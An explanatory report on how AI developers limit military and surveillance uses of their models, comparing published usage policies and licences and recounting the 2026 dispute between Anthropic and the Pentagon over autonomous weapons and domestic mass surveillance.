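# AI developers' remaining limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance

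## What are the two red lines, and which wider bans came before them?

Companies that build large AI models publish rules on how customers may use them. Several of the largest developers once barred all military work, or promised to build nothing for weapons or abusive surveillance. Between 2024 and 2026 they dropped or narrowed most of those bans. Two bans, one on weapons that kill without human control and one on mass surveillance of a country's own people, stayed at the centre of a dispute with the US government. People in the industry call such limits red lines, meaning uses that a developer will not permit for any customer.

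Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out both limits on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), and gave a different reason for each. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, or the Pentagon.) He wrote that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, and that where it is legal, this is only because the law has not caught up with AI. His argument on weapons was mostly about engineering. He wrote that today's models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets on their own, and that the guardrails do not exist yet. But he allowed that such weapons may prove critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. Better models could therefore remove much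 of his objection to the weapons, but they would strengthen his objection to the surveillance.

According to press reports cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Anthropic asked how the Pentagon was using Claude, and officials began to worry that the company might try to restrict them. They asked Anthropic and other developers to allow "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policies for the Pentagon, except on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, which is largely why the dispute centered on those two uses. The disagreement was more about what the Pentagon would be allowed to do than about anything it was known to be doing. The Pentagon is not publicly known to run Claude, or any other leading AI model, inside an autonomous weapon.

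### How much a weapon decides by itself

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by what the human operator does, so a crude weapon can be more autonomous than a sophisticated one.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With the Javelin anti-tank missile, for example, the gunner locks it onto a particular tank, fires and takes cover while the missile steers itself. A semi-autonomous weapon may also find, track and rank possible targets and time the shot on its own, as long as the operator decides which target to attack. This arrangement is usually called "human in the loop".

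With a human-supervised, or "human on the loop", weapon, the machine makes that choice and the operator can stop it. In automatic mode, the Phalanx gun on US warships detects, tracks and fires on incoming missiles while the crew watches and can break off the engagement.

Once someone activates it, a fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets with no further human decision, leaving the human "out of the loop". Israel's Harpy, for example, is a drone with a warhead that flies over an area, searches for radar signals and dives onto a transmitter it finds. A person chooses the area and the type of target, but not the particular radar.

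The border between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on what counts as selecting a target. Under the directive, an operator may select a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, but choosing a type of tank does not count. A munition is therefore semi-autonomous if an officer sends it after a column that scouts have just reported. The same munition is autonomous if the officer sends it to attack any tank of a given model that it meets in a valley.

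Speakers also use the labels differently. The directive counts human-supervised weapons as autonomous because the machine still selects the targets. Amodei uses "fully autonomous" for weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely, which seems to allow a supervised gun like the Phalanx. No definition has international agreement, and Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that some weapons that can work fully autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous ones. A change of settings or orders is enough to make those weapons fully autonomous.

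### What the Pentagon's own policy requires

The United States does not ban fully autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). A 2012 Defense Department directive sets conditions on them. A 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a new working group, but experts told Breaking Defense that it imposed no major new limits.

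The central condition is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government explained in a 2018 paper that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within a single weapon. The Congressional Research Service interprets judgment as broad human involvement in how, when, where and why a force uses the weapon, not control of each shot. A commander who studies an area, decides that the weapon can lawfully operate there and releases it has exercised judgment, even if the weapon then picks every target.

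The military must also test hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for further input. Changes made after the first round of operational testing require further testing.

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both times, joined by the under secretary for research at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

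Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or deployed drones against sudden attack, as long as they fire at equipment and not people. The Phalanx fits this second exemption. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

The directive covers less than its title suggests. It excludes cyber operations, mines and any system that is not a weapon, so software that helps staff sort intelligence or draw up target lists can fall outside it even if it influences who is attacked. It also binds only the Pentagon. According to a commentary from Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, it does not cover the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad, and no government-wide policy governs such weapons in policing or border control.

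The policy's firmness became less clear in 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo on AI in January "apparently" removed the requirement of human judgment. But the Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as in force in March and April, as did Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) that summer. On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

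### What US law allows at home

No single statute defines or forbids "mass domestic surveillance" in the United States. Three main authorities govern surveillance. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches and generally requires police to get a warrant from a judge, based on probable cause, before searching a home or tapping a phone. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) covers spying for foreign intelligence inside the country. Agents who want to wiretap someone there must ordinarily persuade a special court that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A 2008 amendment lets agencies target foreigners abroad through American communications companies without a court order for each person, and this also collects messages that Americans exchange with them. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, governs most other intelligence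 work, chiefly collection overseas. Agencies need no court order to target foreigners abroad under it, but they may keep and share what they learn about Americans only under rules approved by the attorney general.

The term "US person" covers citizens and lawful permanent residents wherever they are, along with most American companies and associations. A rule against surveillance of US persons would therefore protect a citizen living in Paris but not a foreign student in Chicago, while a rule against surveillance of people in the United States would protect the student but not the citizen. The Fourth Amendment generally protects anyone living in the country, including foreign students.

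Amodei pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may mean little by itself, but AI can assemble millions of them into a picture of any person's life. A promise to obey the law therefore doesn't rule out mass surveillance. The White House memorandum of June 2026 bars national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but it doesn't restrict lawful purchases of data.

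### Three places where a limit can sit

Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) lists three tools a developer can use to set limits: public usage policies, restrictive contract clauses and safety filters in the technology itself. They differ in who can change them and in what happens when a customer ignores them.

A usage policy is a developer's public rules for everyone who uses its models. The developer writes it alone and can change it at any time. Anyone can read it, so changes are easy to notice, but a government customer may have negotiated different terms.

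Those terms are in the contract. Neither side can change a contract alone, and a court can enforce it, but the public often never sees the text. A government supplier may also have to keep working even if it believes the government has broken the terms. Trope notes in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that contracts under the standard federal purchasing rules require this while the two sides settle a dispute.

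The third place for a limit is the safety stack, which consists of the training that teaches a model to refuse some requests, the filters on inputs and outputs, the classifiers that flag misuse, and the staff and software that monitor all of it. A limit here works at the moment of use, without legal action, but it can only stop misuse that the stack can recognise. A request to summarise a thousand location records looks much the same whether the purpose is to find a missing person or to track protesters.

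In early 2026, Anthropic was reportedly ready to bend its usage policy for the Pentagon, but Fortune (2026) reported that it kept its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance in both its contract terms and the safeguards built into Claude. The Pentagon wanted both removed. If Anthropic had given up the contract terms but kept the safeguards, Claude could still have refused a task that the contract allowed.

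### How the wider bans went, 2018 to 2025

The best-known early ban came out of a staff protest. Google had a Pentagon contract, Project Maven, to label cars, buildings and people in drone footage. In the spring of 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel it and to promise never to build "warfare technology". Trope recounts that Google did not cancel the contract but declined to seek follow-on work.

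That June Google published AI principles that named four kinds of applications it would not pursue. These included weapons or other technology whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Both pledges were much broader than today's red lines, because the weapons pledge applied whether or not a human decided to fire, and the surveillance pledge was not limited to a government's own population. Google said at the time that the principles still allowed other military work.

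On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles with a version that dropped all four exclusions, including those on weapons and surveillance. The new version kept general commitments to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had changed its rules a year earlier. Until January 2024, its usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as separate examples. The revision of 10 January removed "military and warfare" but kept a rule against using the service to develop or use weapons. As worded, the earlier policy had banned all military uses, including paperwork as well as targeting.

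Meta distributes its Llama models as files that customers run on their own computers, so its main control over customers was the licence, which barred military, warfare and espionage uses. On 4 November 2024 Meta announced an exception for the United States, the world's largest military customer. It was making Llama available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. The ban stayed in the licence for everyone else.

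Anthropic's usage policy prohibited particular uses, including weapons design and several kinds of surveillance, rather than all military use. In June 2024 it disclosed that it had written exceptions into contracts with selected government agencies, allowing them to use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. The restrictions on weapons, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations remained. A year later Anthropic also introduced models for national security customers that refuse less often when handling classified material.

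In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Seven months later, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's contracts with the department had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

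## Which military and surveillance bans remain in developers' public rules?

Anthropic's two limits became widely known through a dispute over a government contract, but most customers never negotiate one. A start-up, newspaper or county sheriff who opens an account accepts the developer's public usage policy as it stands. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies forbid far more than the two limits do, while Google and Elon Musk's AI company have no rule that names conventional weapons. The phrase "mass domestic surveillance" appears only in OpenAI's policy, and "fully autonomous weapon" appears in none of the four.

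The two strictest policies are also the newest. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from 17 December 2024.

Musk's company, which makes the Grok models, was called xAI until it merged into his rocket company, SpaceX. Chu (2026) reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* that the company had changed its name again, to SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence". SpaceXSI's (2026) acceptable use policy took effect on 14 August.

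Meta sets its rules separately for each model that people can download. Its *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, for a 2024 model, strictly limits military work. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer under a standard software licence with no rules on use. Mistral in France and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China have released models on similar terms.

| Rules and date | Developing weapons | Targeting or use of force | Surveillance | Who can get an exemption |
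|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Banned, including conventional weapons | Banned, even if a human decides | Bans tracking anyone without consent, and most police uses | "Certain governmental customers", by contract |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Banned, "including conventional weapons or CBRNE" | Bans weapons use; approved government users must keep human judgment over force | Bans profiling people without authorisation; approved government users may not carry out "mass domestic surveillance" | Specific partners, case by case |
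| Google, December 2024 | No specific rule | No specific rule | Bans content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent" | Anyone, if substantial public benefits outweigh the harm |
| SpaceXSI, August 2026 | Bans only biological, chemical and mass-destruction weapons | No specific rule; general bans on harming life and on high-stakes automated decisions | No specific rule for states; bans espionage, stalking and privacy violations | None in the policy |
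| Meta, Llama 3, 2024 | Bans military uses, guns and "illegal weapons" | Covered by the ban on military uses | Bans espionage, and use of sensitive data without legally required consent | Government agencies and others, case by case |
| Muse Glimmer (2026), Mistral Large 3 (2025), DeepSeek-R1 (2025), Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025), as downloads | No rule | No rule | No rule | Nobody needs one |

### Weapons

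Nearly every developer that writes a weapons rule bans weapons of mass destruction, and SpaceXSI's rule covers only those. Its customers may not develop "bioweapons, chemical weapons, or weapons of mass destruction", and the policy does not mention rifles, missiles or armed drones. Such a ban costs a developer very little, because treaties outlaw biological and chemical weapons and hardly any lawful customer wants help with them. Conventional weapons are legal products with large manufacturers and government buyers, so a developer that refuses this work gives up revenue. That is probably the main reason so few rules cover them.

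Google's public rules do not even name weapons of mass destruction. Asking its models for a nerve agent recipe would instead break its rule against instructions for making illegal substances.

Anthropic has the most detailed weapons clause. Customers may not design, produce, modify or test weapons, mount them on drones, vehicles or any other unmanned platform, or develop or operate software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement". A further item bars work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from design through to planning their deployment. Anthropic's surveillance clause also forbids "battlefield management".

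These rules apply even when a human decides whether to fire. If a contractor used Claude to write software that ranks targets for an artillery officer, who then chose which to shell, the Pentagon's directive would treat the weapon as semi-autonomous and exempt it from senior review. Amodei's red line would not cover it either, but the contractor would still break Anthropic's public policy. Anthropic bars particular uses rather than lines of business, so an arms manufacturer can still be a customer, and the same contractor could use Claude for payroll.

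Anthropic allows Claude to control civilian machines, such as warehouse robots and delivery vehicles, without a person approving each movement. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time, and the machine must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection. This is close to the human-on-the-loop arrangement that the Pentagon allows for some defensive guns, but ordinary customers cannot use Claude this way for weapons.

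A single line in OpenAI's rules forbids "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). Because it includes procurement, the line, read literally, would stop a police armourer from getting help with an order for pistols. A separate rule forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions without human review in areas that include national security, intelligence and law enforcement. An ordinary customer who connected an OpenAI model to a weapon would therefore break two rules, and a government customer exempt from the first would still be subject to the second.

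SpaceXSI's rules have two general clauses that could bar autonomous weapons, depending on how literally they are read. Customers may not "critically harm" human life, and they may not make high-stakes automated decisions that affect a person's safety. A drone that chose and killed its own targets would seem to break both rules. But a reading of the first clause that barred the drone would also bar a bomber with a human crew, and the examples given for the second are about credit, housing, jobs and medicine. The company has a Pentagon contract, so it probably doesn't read the first clause this way for its military customers.

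Google made its 2018 pledge on weapons in its AI principles, which described what Google itself would design and deploy. Its rules for customers are in a separate document, and the December 2024 version had no weapons clause, so when Google deleted the pledge two months later, nothing in those rules replaced it. The closest rule forbids content that facilitates violence.

Google Cloud, which serves corporate and government customers, has its own policy. An earlier version (Google, 2025) forbade "illegal activity", with terrorism and deadly violence as examples. That wording would not have covered a lawful air strike.

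Google's present position on autonomous weapons comes from a press statement, which sets no rule for customers. Schoon's *Google’s updated Pentagon deal uses Gemini for ‘any lawful government purpose’* quotes the company as committed to a consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight".

Amazon has come closest to putting the red line on autonomous weapons into a public rule. The 2023 version of the responsible AI policy of Amazon Web Services, its cloud business, barred customers from using its AI services to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control. This is much narrower than Anthropic's clause, since a customer could still build the weapon and use AI to aim it, but unlike the broader bans, it specifically addresses autonomy.

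Meta's Llama 3 policy is the most restrictive on military use. Among activities that risk death or bodily harm, it forbids "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". It also forbids any activity covered by ITAR, the American export rules for arms and defence technology. A company that makes parts for military night-vision goggles might therefore be unable to use Llama 3 on that work, even for routine engineering. Like OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare" uses, which lasted until January 2024, Meta's ban depends as much on who is doing the work as on what the model does.

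### Surveillance

The red line on surveillance concerns a government watching its own population on a large scale. Developers' public policies are mostly based on individual privacy instead, and they rarely mention scale or which country a person lives in.

Google's clause forbids content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent". As worded, it protects one person tracked by a former partner as well as a million people tracked by a state, including foreigners abroad, whom the red lines leave out. But the clause is in a list of rules about "generating or distributing content", and it is not obvious how that phrase applies to an agency that feeds location records into a model and reads the answer privately.

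Anthropic's rules are more specific. They bar customers from tracking people without consent by monitoring their location, biometrics, movements, online activities, communications or associations, whether in real time or "through analysis of previously collected data". Including existing data matters because much surveillance now starts with data that someone else has already collected. Customers also may not build or improve tools for such surveillance, or use Claude to identify material for a government to censor.

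A hypothetical case brings out the differences between the firms. A police department legally buys a month of phone locations from a data broker and asks a model which phones were near a protest, and where those phones spend the night. The wording has these consequences:

- Anthropic forbids it outright, because the people did not consent and the policy covers data collected earlier.
- OpenAI requires approval before anyone uses its services for law enforcement at all, and it forbids customers to aggregate or profile private information without authorisation from the people concerned.
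- Google's clause on tracking seems to forbid it, subject to the doubt about "content".
- Meta's Llama 3 rule restricts sensitive personal data only where the customer lacks the "rights and consents required by applicable laws". If the purchase was legal, the rule probably does not apply.
- SpaceXSI forbids use that "infringes, misappropriates, or violates" someone's privacy, so the answer again depends largely on what the law protects.

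The important difference is between rules that require consent and rules that require legality, because a legality rule prohibits nothing that the law already permits. American agencies can lawfully buy a good deal of personal data without a warrant, so in the United States the type of rule determines whether a developer allows surveillance that uses such data.

Several of the more specific bans closely follow the European Union AI Act's list of prohibited practices, which began to apply in February 2025. OpenAI forbids social scoring, real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, inferring emotions at work or in schools, and predicting crimes from personal traits or profiling alone. Anthropic forbids sorting people by biometric data to infer their race, political opinions or trade union membership. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national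 security purposes, and its list was designed mainly with employers, shops, schools and police in mind.

Some of the bans that developers copied from the EU AI Act are stricter than the original. The Act lets police use real-time biometric identification in a few cases, such as a search for a kidnapping victim, but OpenAI's rule has no such exception. Anthropic bans predictive policing without qualification, while OpenAI bans predictions based "solely" on traits or profiling, which doesn't rule out a system that also uses other evidence.

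Police forces face the tightest limits under Anthropic's policy. Customers may not use Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, charge, arrest, sentence or release, though law enforcement agencies may use it for legal research. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* (2025) kept the company's restrictions on police surveillance, profiling and biometric monitoring. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* summarises a Semafor report that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by these restrictions.

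Microsoft's stated position against mass surveillance covers foreign as well as domestic surveillance. In September 2025 it cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that the Israeli military was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote at the time that the company does not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians. He did not limit this to domestic surveillance, and the people recorded were not Israeli citizens living in Israel.

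### Who can get an exemption

Governments are the customers most able to field autonomous weapons or watch a whole population, and they are also the most likely to get an exemption. The strictest rules in the table therefore bind the customers least able to do what those rules prohibit. How much protection the public rules give depends on the terms of the exemptions.

Anthropic may sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt its restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, if it judges the contract's own restrictions and safeguards adequate to limit the harm. The clause sets no minimum restrictions, and nothing in the public policy would stop Anthropic from signing a contract that allowed fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance if it found the safeguards adequate. Its red lines against those two uses appear in its contracts and its executives'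 statements, but the public policy does not distinguish them from its other restrictions.

Anthropic's 2024 exceptions for foreign intelligence analysis illustrate this kind of contract, which permits a list of named uses and leaves every other restriction in place. *Expanding access to Claude for government* gives three examples of the permitted work: combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activities. Anthropic at first limited the exceptions to its less powerful models. An "all lawful uses" clause, by contrast, permits everything the law doesn't forbid.

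In the latest revision of its policy, OpenAI added a requirement for its "review and approval" before anyone uses its services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence. It may then grant exceptions that apply only to the approved partner, use and conditions.

Unlike Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's also sets minimum requirements that apply despite any exemption. Every government customer must preserve human judgment and accountability over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, and must comply with the ban on mass domestic surveillance in the national security principles that OpenAI published in July 2026. The ban covers a government's surveillance of its own population and of other people within its jurisdiction. The principles also allow weapons that act without a human decision on each action, so the requirement on the use of force is weaker than the phrase "human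 judgment" might suggest.

Some of OpenAI's other bans are less clear. The policy introduces its list on face recognition and biometric identification with "you may never use our services for", but OpenAI can grant exceptions to "certain restrictions" and does not list which ones. It is therefore unclear from the text whether an approved police force could get permission to run live face recognition in a public square.

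Google has no clause specifically for governments. It may make exceptions for anyone, on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harm. The public-benefit test is the loosest in the table, because almost any security agency would say its work has such benefits, and Google alone decides whether they outweigh the harm.

SpaceXSI's policy exempts no class of customer, and its only exception allows bypassing the company's safeguards with written consent. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 27 October, require business customers to follow the policy and to impose rules on their own users that protect the company at least as well. Taken literally, the ban on espionage would prevent an intelligence agency from using Grok for its main work. A government that wants to use Grok this way would need different terms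 in its own contract, which the public might never see.

Meta considers requests for exceptions to its Llama rules one at a time. Its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* invites researchers, government agencies and others whose use is prohibited to email a detailed request. Meta also announced an exception in November 2024 for American defence agencies and their contractors, so an American military customer has had an easier path than, say, a Brazilian one.

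### Police use of face recognition

In June 2020, years before the dispute over the red lines, Microsoft and Amazon restricted sales of face recognition to American police. Studies had found that such systems made more errors on women and on people with darker skin. Protests over the police killing of George Floyd were also under way, and critics feared that police would use the systems to identify protesters.

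Amazon paused police use of Rekognition, its face-matching service, for one year to give Congress time to pass rules. Congress did not pass any, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the pause indefinitely. The pause covers police use of face comparison in criminal investigations, but police may still use the service to look for missing people.

Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to US police departments until there was a national law grounded in human rights. In May 2024 it barred customers of its Azure OpenAI service, through which it sells OpenAI's models to businesses, from using the service for face recognition by or for US police departments. It also barred police anywhere in the world from using the service with body or dashboard cameras to identify people in public in real time.

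Both limits were still in force in 2025. They have no end date, and either company can lift its own without anyone's agreement. They are also narrow. A rule for police departments may not cover the armed forces or an intelligence agency, and Amazon's pause applies to one feature of one product. Newer policies for general-purpose models apply more widely. Anthropic's ban on face recognition covers every customer that lacks a special contract, and OpenAI bars anyone from building face databases without the consent of the people in them.

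### Models that anyone can download

All these rules are written for customers who send requests to the developer's computers, or to a cloud company that runs the model for the developer. The developer can then look for misuse and close accounts. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model privately, change it and share copies.

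A usage ban is much harder to enforce when people can download the model. Meta states in its answers to developers that once someone has downloaded a Llama model, the company "cannot access, view, or use your inputs or outputs". Meta has no account to suspend, so it can only rely on the licence, the legal document that gives people permission to use the model.

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* makes that permission conditional on the acceptable use policy, so an arms maker who breaks the policy also breaks the licence, and Meta could sue if it found out. In its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, Meta asks the public to report violations by email, and in most cases it has few other ways to learn of them.

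On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted an early Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. The work came to light because the researchers had described it in a published paper. Meta replied that the use was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it could not take the model back. Three days later, Meta announced the exception to its ban on military use for American defence agencies. The ban still applied to the Chinese army.

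An engineer can retrain a downloaded model, and the result may have a new name and a new owner. Some licences therefore extend their restrictions to adapted models. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which covers a set of medical models, applies its bans to both the originals and "Model Derivatives". This gives Google a legal claim against later users who may never have dealt with it, but does not help Google find them.

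Other developers publish weights under general-purpose open-source licences, chiefly Apache 2.0 and the MIT licence. These licences, written for ordinary software, require users to keep the copyright and licence notices but don't restrict use, so military users have the same rights as anyone else. DeepSeek's licence for its V3 model, released in December 2024, banned all military use. Weeks later, in January 2025, the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, under the MIT licence. Alibaba published its Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0 in April 2025, and Mistral used the same licence for Mistral Large 3 in December 2025.

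Meta has now made the same change for at least one model. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released the model on 10 August under Apache 2.0, and Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) lists the same licence. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights file), and Meta designed it to be small enough for people to run on their own machines. A defence contractor that needed special permission to use Llama 3 can use Muse Glimmer without asking.

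Commercial pressure favours simpler licences. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, a programmer's notes on the release, Willison (2026) welcomed the "clean" Apache licence as an improvement on the "janky" Llama ones. Many developers share that preference, with good reason. A company that builds a product on Llama has to check its plans against a long list of prohibitions, some of them surprising, while Apache 2.0 requires no such check. Meta's own example is an electricity company, which may not use Llama to manage a city's grid because the policy forbids the operation of critical infrastructure.

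A developer can still state its wishes in a model card, an information sheet published with the model that often lists "out of scope" uses. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a survey from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, points out that model cards are not enforceable contracts and that licences don't generally refer to them. If the card for an Apache-licensed model listed warfare as out of scope, a customer could ignore it without breaking any agreement.

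The choice of licence is also hard to undo. Apache 2.0 grants its copyright permission irrevocably to anyone who follows its few conditions. Meta could ban military use of the next version of Muse Glimmer, but people who downloaded the first version could keep using it for any purpose, and so could anyone they gave a copy to.

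## Did Anthropic's limits hold when the Pentagon demanded their removal?

Anthropic kept its two limits and lost most of its classified Pentagon work as a result. The Pentagon needed Anthropic's agreement to change the contract terms for Claude, and Anthropic refused in February 2026. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to national security. Two courts have since ruled on those actions, one mostly for Anthropic and the other for the Pentagon.

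### From contract to ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute and sets out the facts that neither side contested. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and had their own version, Claude Gov, from March 2025. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. The July 2025 agreement was worth up to $200 million and was to run for two years.

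Throughout this period, the terms for Pentagon users prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". They were otherwise looser than Anthropic's public policy. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, in addition to the foreign intelligence analysis covered by the 2024 exception. Lin found no sign that the Pentagon had regarded the two prohibitions as a security problem before the dispute.

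In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Starting on 4 December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months.

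On 9 January 2026, in a memorandum on AI strategy, Hegseth instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. An exception for Anthropic would now have contradicted this written instruction, so a compromise probably became harder.

Meanwhile the argument became public. On 15 January, Amodei sent Michael a detailed, deferential explanation of his proposed terms. That month he also published a long essay calling for a hard line against AI abuses within democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. People close to the talks told reporters about both sides' positions, and Amodei and Michael each complained about the coverage. Michael later cited Anthropic's publicity as a reason to call the company a security risk.

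Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, attended, and the government did not dispute her account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and that none of them would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

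Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that bars a supplier's products from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work on them. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to justify together, because if the government considers Claude too dangerous to use, it should not force Anthropic to supply it.

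Amodei refused on 26 February. In his public statement he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. In his emails he had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

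### The ban, the designations and the removal order

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order on his social network, Truth Social, telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not cooperate during that time.

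A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this covered far more than military work. An aircraft maker that used Claude to answer questions from airline customers would have had to give up either Claude or its Pentagon contracts.

Agencies reacted within days, some within hours. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Claude on its AI platform, and the government's personnel office blocked access. State Department officials gave instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic. The Treasury stopped using Claude, and the agency that looks after the nuclear arsenal issued stop-work orders.

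The Pentagon produced the formal justification after the posts. Michael wrote a four-page memo dated 2 March, the next business day. Hegseth made the determination on 3 March under two laws, 10 U.S.C. 3252, which Congress passed in 2010, and 41 U.S.C. 4713, which dates from 2018. Both let the Pentagon exclude suppliers to protect its information technology from tampering. Anthropic received notice on 4 March.

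Later that week the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days and to write the ban into contracts with defence companies. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the order as requiring removal "as soon as practical", with 180 days as the limit.

Negotiations were continuing, though. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said the two sides were "very close". Two days earlier, Michael had described Anthropic as a hostile company and an unacceptable threat to national security.

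### The Pentagon's case

Pentagon officials said they did not want to use Claude for either purpose. They objected to a supplier having the power to forbid lawful operations. The president commands the armed forces and answers to voters, and Congress can change the law if it dislikes what the military does, but a company's executives answer to neither. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

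This argument applies even if Anthropic's limits are sensible. If one supplier can write its own ethical limits into a contract, others can too, and some will have worse judgment. Military planners would have to keep track of which uses each firm prohibits, and a new chief executive could change those rules.

A contractual limit also has borderline cases. For example, officers using Claude to help coordinate a base's defence against a swarm of drones might disagree about whether this counts as lethal autonomous warfare, and somebody would have to decide quickly. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Michael took this as a demand for a role in approving operations. It was also an offer to relax the limits in particular cases, though it might be of little use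 to an officer under attack.

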